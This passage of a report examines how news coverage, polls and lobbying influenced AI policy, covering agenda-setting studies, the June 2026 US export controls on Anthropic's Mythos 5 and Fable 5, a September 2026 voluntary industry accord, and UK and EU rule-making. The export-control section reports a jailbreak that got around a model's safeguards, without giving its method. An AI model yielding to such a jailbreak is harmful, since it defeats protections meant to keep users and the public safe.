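These cases suggest that legislators respond to frames their party already has a position on, such as racial justice, and are more flexible about a problem that seems new. But in both states the content of the bill changed along with the frame. The final Idaho bill required less than the original, and that change would have won votes under any frame. The researchers also studied only bills that passed, so they could not say how often a change of frame fails.

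### When coverage moves the political agenda

Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983), in *Media and Agenda Setting*, studied the effects of a 1981 NBC television investigation of fraud in home health care. Because they knew about the broadcast in advance, they could randomly assign members of the public to watch it or another programme, and interview policymakers and interest group leaders before and after. The public and the policymakers came to see the issue as more important, but the interest group leaders did not.

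Congress then took up the subject. Cook and her colleagues found that the journalists had been working with Senate staff, and that this collaboration, rather than the change in public opinion after the broadcast, led to the policy response.

Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst (2006) reviewed the wider literature in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* and found contradictory results. They proposed that coverage's effect on the political agenda depends on the issue, the type of coverage and the political situation. They expected coverage to produce symbolic responses, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, more easily than substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. They also expected it to have less influence during election campaigns, when parties try to keep to their own subjects. By that reasoning, a news story was less likely to change policy in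 September 2026, during an election campaign, than at other times.

The size of the September story may have made up for that. In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (2017), Walgrave, Amber Boydstun and two colleagues found that coverage had a greater effect on the number of US congressional hearings when it came as a media storm. Hearings are evidence of attention, though, and most do not lead to a law.

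For AI, the best statistical evidence comes from before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 posts by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He tested whether attention in one group helps to predict later attention in another. In simplified form, the model is

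C(t) = a + b × C(t − 1) + d × P(t − 1) + error

where C is the number of congressional posts in a period and P the number of public ones. If d is reliably above zero, public attention predicts what Congress posts next, even after allowing for what Congress was already posting.

Public attention predicted congressional attention, and this was the strongest relationship among the public, Congress and the newspaper. But it held only for AI in general and for its economic side. When the public posted more about ethics, Congress did not then pay more attention to the subject.

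Schiff warns that his method supports only limited conclusions about causes. For example, if a company announces a new product, ordinary users may post about it on Monday and congressional offices on Thursday, without either influencing the other. Congress also posted very little about AI, less than one message per member per year. State legislators might behave differently. *Bottom Up?*, which analysed 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that they respond to local concerns and regional media as well as national debates.

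### Politicians' guesses about voters

Politicians who want to follow public opinion often misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared what 3,765 state-level politicians thought their constituents believed on nine issues with the constituents' actual opinions. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so more. AI was not among the issues and did not divide the parties neatly, so the study cannot show which way politicians misjudge voters on AI.

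News coverage could correct such errors or add to them. A congressman who judged his constituents by the headlines of September 2026 might have thought they had suddenly turned against AI, even though Quinnipiac's figures on AI's harm in daily life had hardly changed since March.

Better information about public opinion can change legislators' votes. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of the state's 70 representatives. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

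Campaigners who publish polls hope for the same effect. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19 per cent were more excited, and urged lawmakers to act. Many lawmakers may never have read it. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 US legislators data on their constituents' opinions, only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better at judging those opinions afterwards.

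### The export controls of June 2026

On 11 June, Warner told the Senate Banking Committee about Mythos. The next afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and the newly released Fable 5, according to the company statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

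According to OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), the government's stated concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials said Amazon had reported the problem and the White House had asked the NSA to check it. By their account, officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The officials described export controls as "a last resort".

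Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could do the same with other available models (Fortune, 2026). The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, but both described it as the subject of the dispute. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, a senior official also attributed the controls to the company's response to the government's concerns.

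None of these accounts mentions Warner's speech. News coverage of the speech is an even less likely cause, because The Economist quoted it two days after the order and the false breach story spread a week later. Officials could have watched the hearing, but Amazon's tests and the NSA's check must have taken some time, so they had probably begun before Warner spoke.

The NSA may partly explain why the order came so soon after the speech. Warner got his information from the agency's director, and the White House consulted the same agency about the jailbreak. If NSA staff were already alarmed by what Mythos could do, they could have influenced both the senator and the administration, without the speech causing the order. This is only a possibility, since it is unclear from the accounts whether the authorised test of Mythos influenced the decision.

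Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, as Axios noted when it broke the news of the order, so relations were bad before anyone reported a jailbreak. Officials also have an interest in justifying their own decisions, and one would expect them to call this one "a last resort". Internal messages from before 11 June would be better evidence. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

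### From "hoax" to a signed accord

On 14 September, the day of his "hoax" posts, Trump also called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live interview at a technology conference. According to Basu, Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia signed the accord two weeks later.

The coverage is one of several things that could have led to the accord.

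| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The September coverage | Trump, Vance and congressional leaders all responded to it within a week | An executive order had already called for a voluntary framework in June |
| The summer's hacking incidents | Trump spoke of "looking at controls" in late July | He still dismissed the fears in mid-September |
| Lobbying | The companies signed terms that were not legally binding, which most firms would prefer to a law | Nobody has published a record of how the terms were negotiated |
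| Polls and the election | Majorities wanted slower development, and the midterms were five weeks away | Trump had just attacked the people who wanted it slower |
| Security advice | National security specialists were already worried | No briefing that led to the accord is publicly known |

The incidents had prompted official action before Coxon became publicly known. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues record that by early August a House subcommittee on cybersecurity had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Polls were also becoming harder for policymakers to ignore. Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of voters in one poll backed a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

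Trump may not have changed his mind. In his posts, he attacked regulation and the people calling for it, but he could think the fears are a hoax and still sign an accord that imposes no legal duties, particularly if it weakens the case for a binding law. The survey of state legislators suggests that Republicans tend to prefer this kind of light oversight. The coverage may therefore have affected the accord's timing, or how publicly Trump presented it, more than what it required. An account from the people who drafted it could settle this, but none seems to have appeared.

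He also signed an executive order on 29 September that required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord had not faded by December. If Trump had acted only to satisfy reporters, one would expect it to fade along with the story. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are still voluntary, and it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them. In June, by contrast, the government imposed a binding order after a mostly private dispute.

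### Attention and binding rules in Britain and the EU

In Britain, ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, briefed parliamentarians one by one instead of relying on news coverage to reach them. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for rules on the most powerful AI, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. They included members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group's founder said that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers, despite repeated warnings from experts.

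Eleven MPs from three parties later sponsored an amendment that would give ministers legal powers over AI emergencies and require a government report on their possible causes, including superintelligence. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. By then, the briefings had gained public support from politicians and a place on the parliamentary agenda, but they had not led to a binding rule.

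The European Union has binding rules on AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT drew worldwide attention, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of the large models behind such chatbots. The law adopted in 2024 includes rules for these models, with fines for companies that break them. The attention probably made those rules stricter, but EU governments had been discussing a provision on general-purpose AI since November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. It also helped that legislators already had a bill to amend when the subject became urgent.
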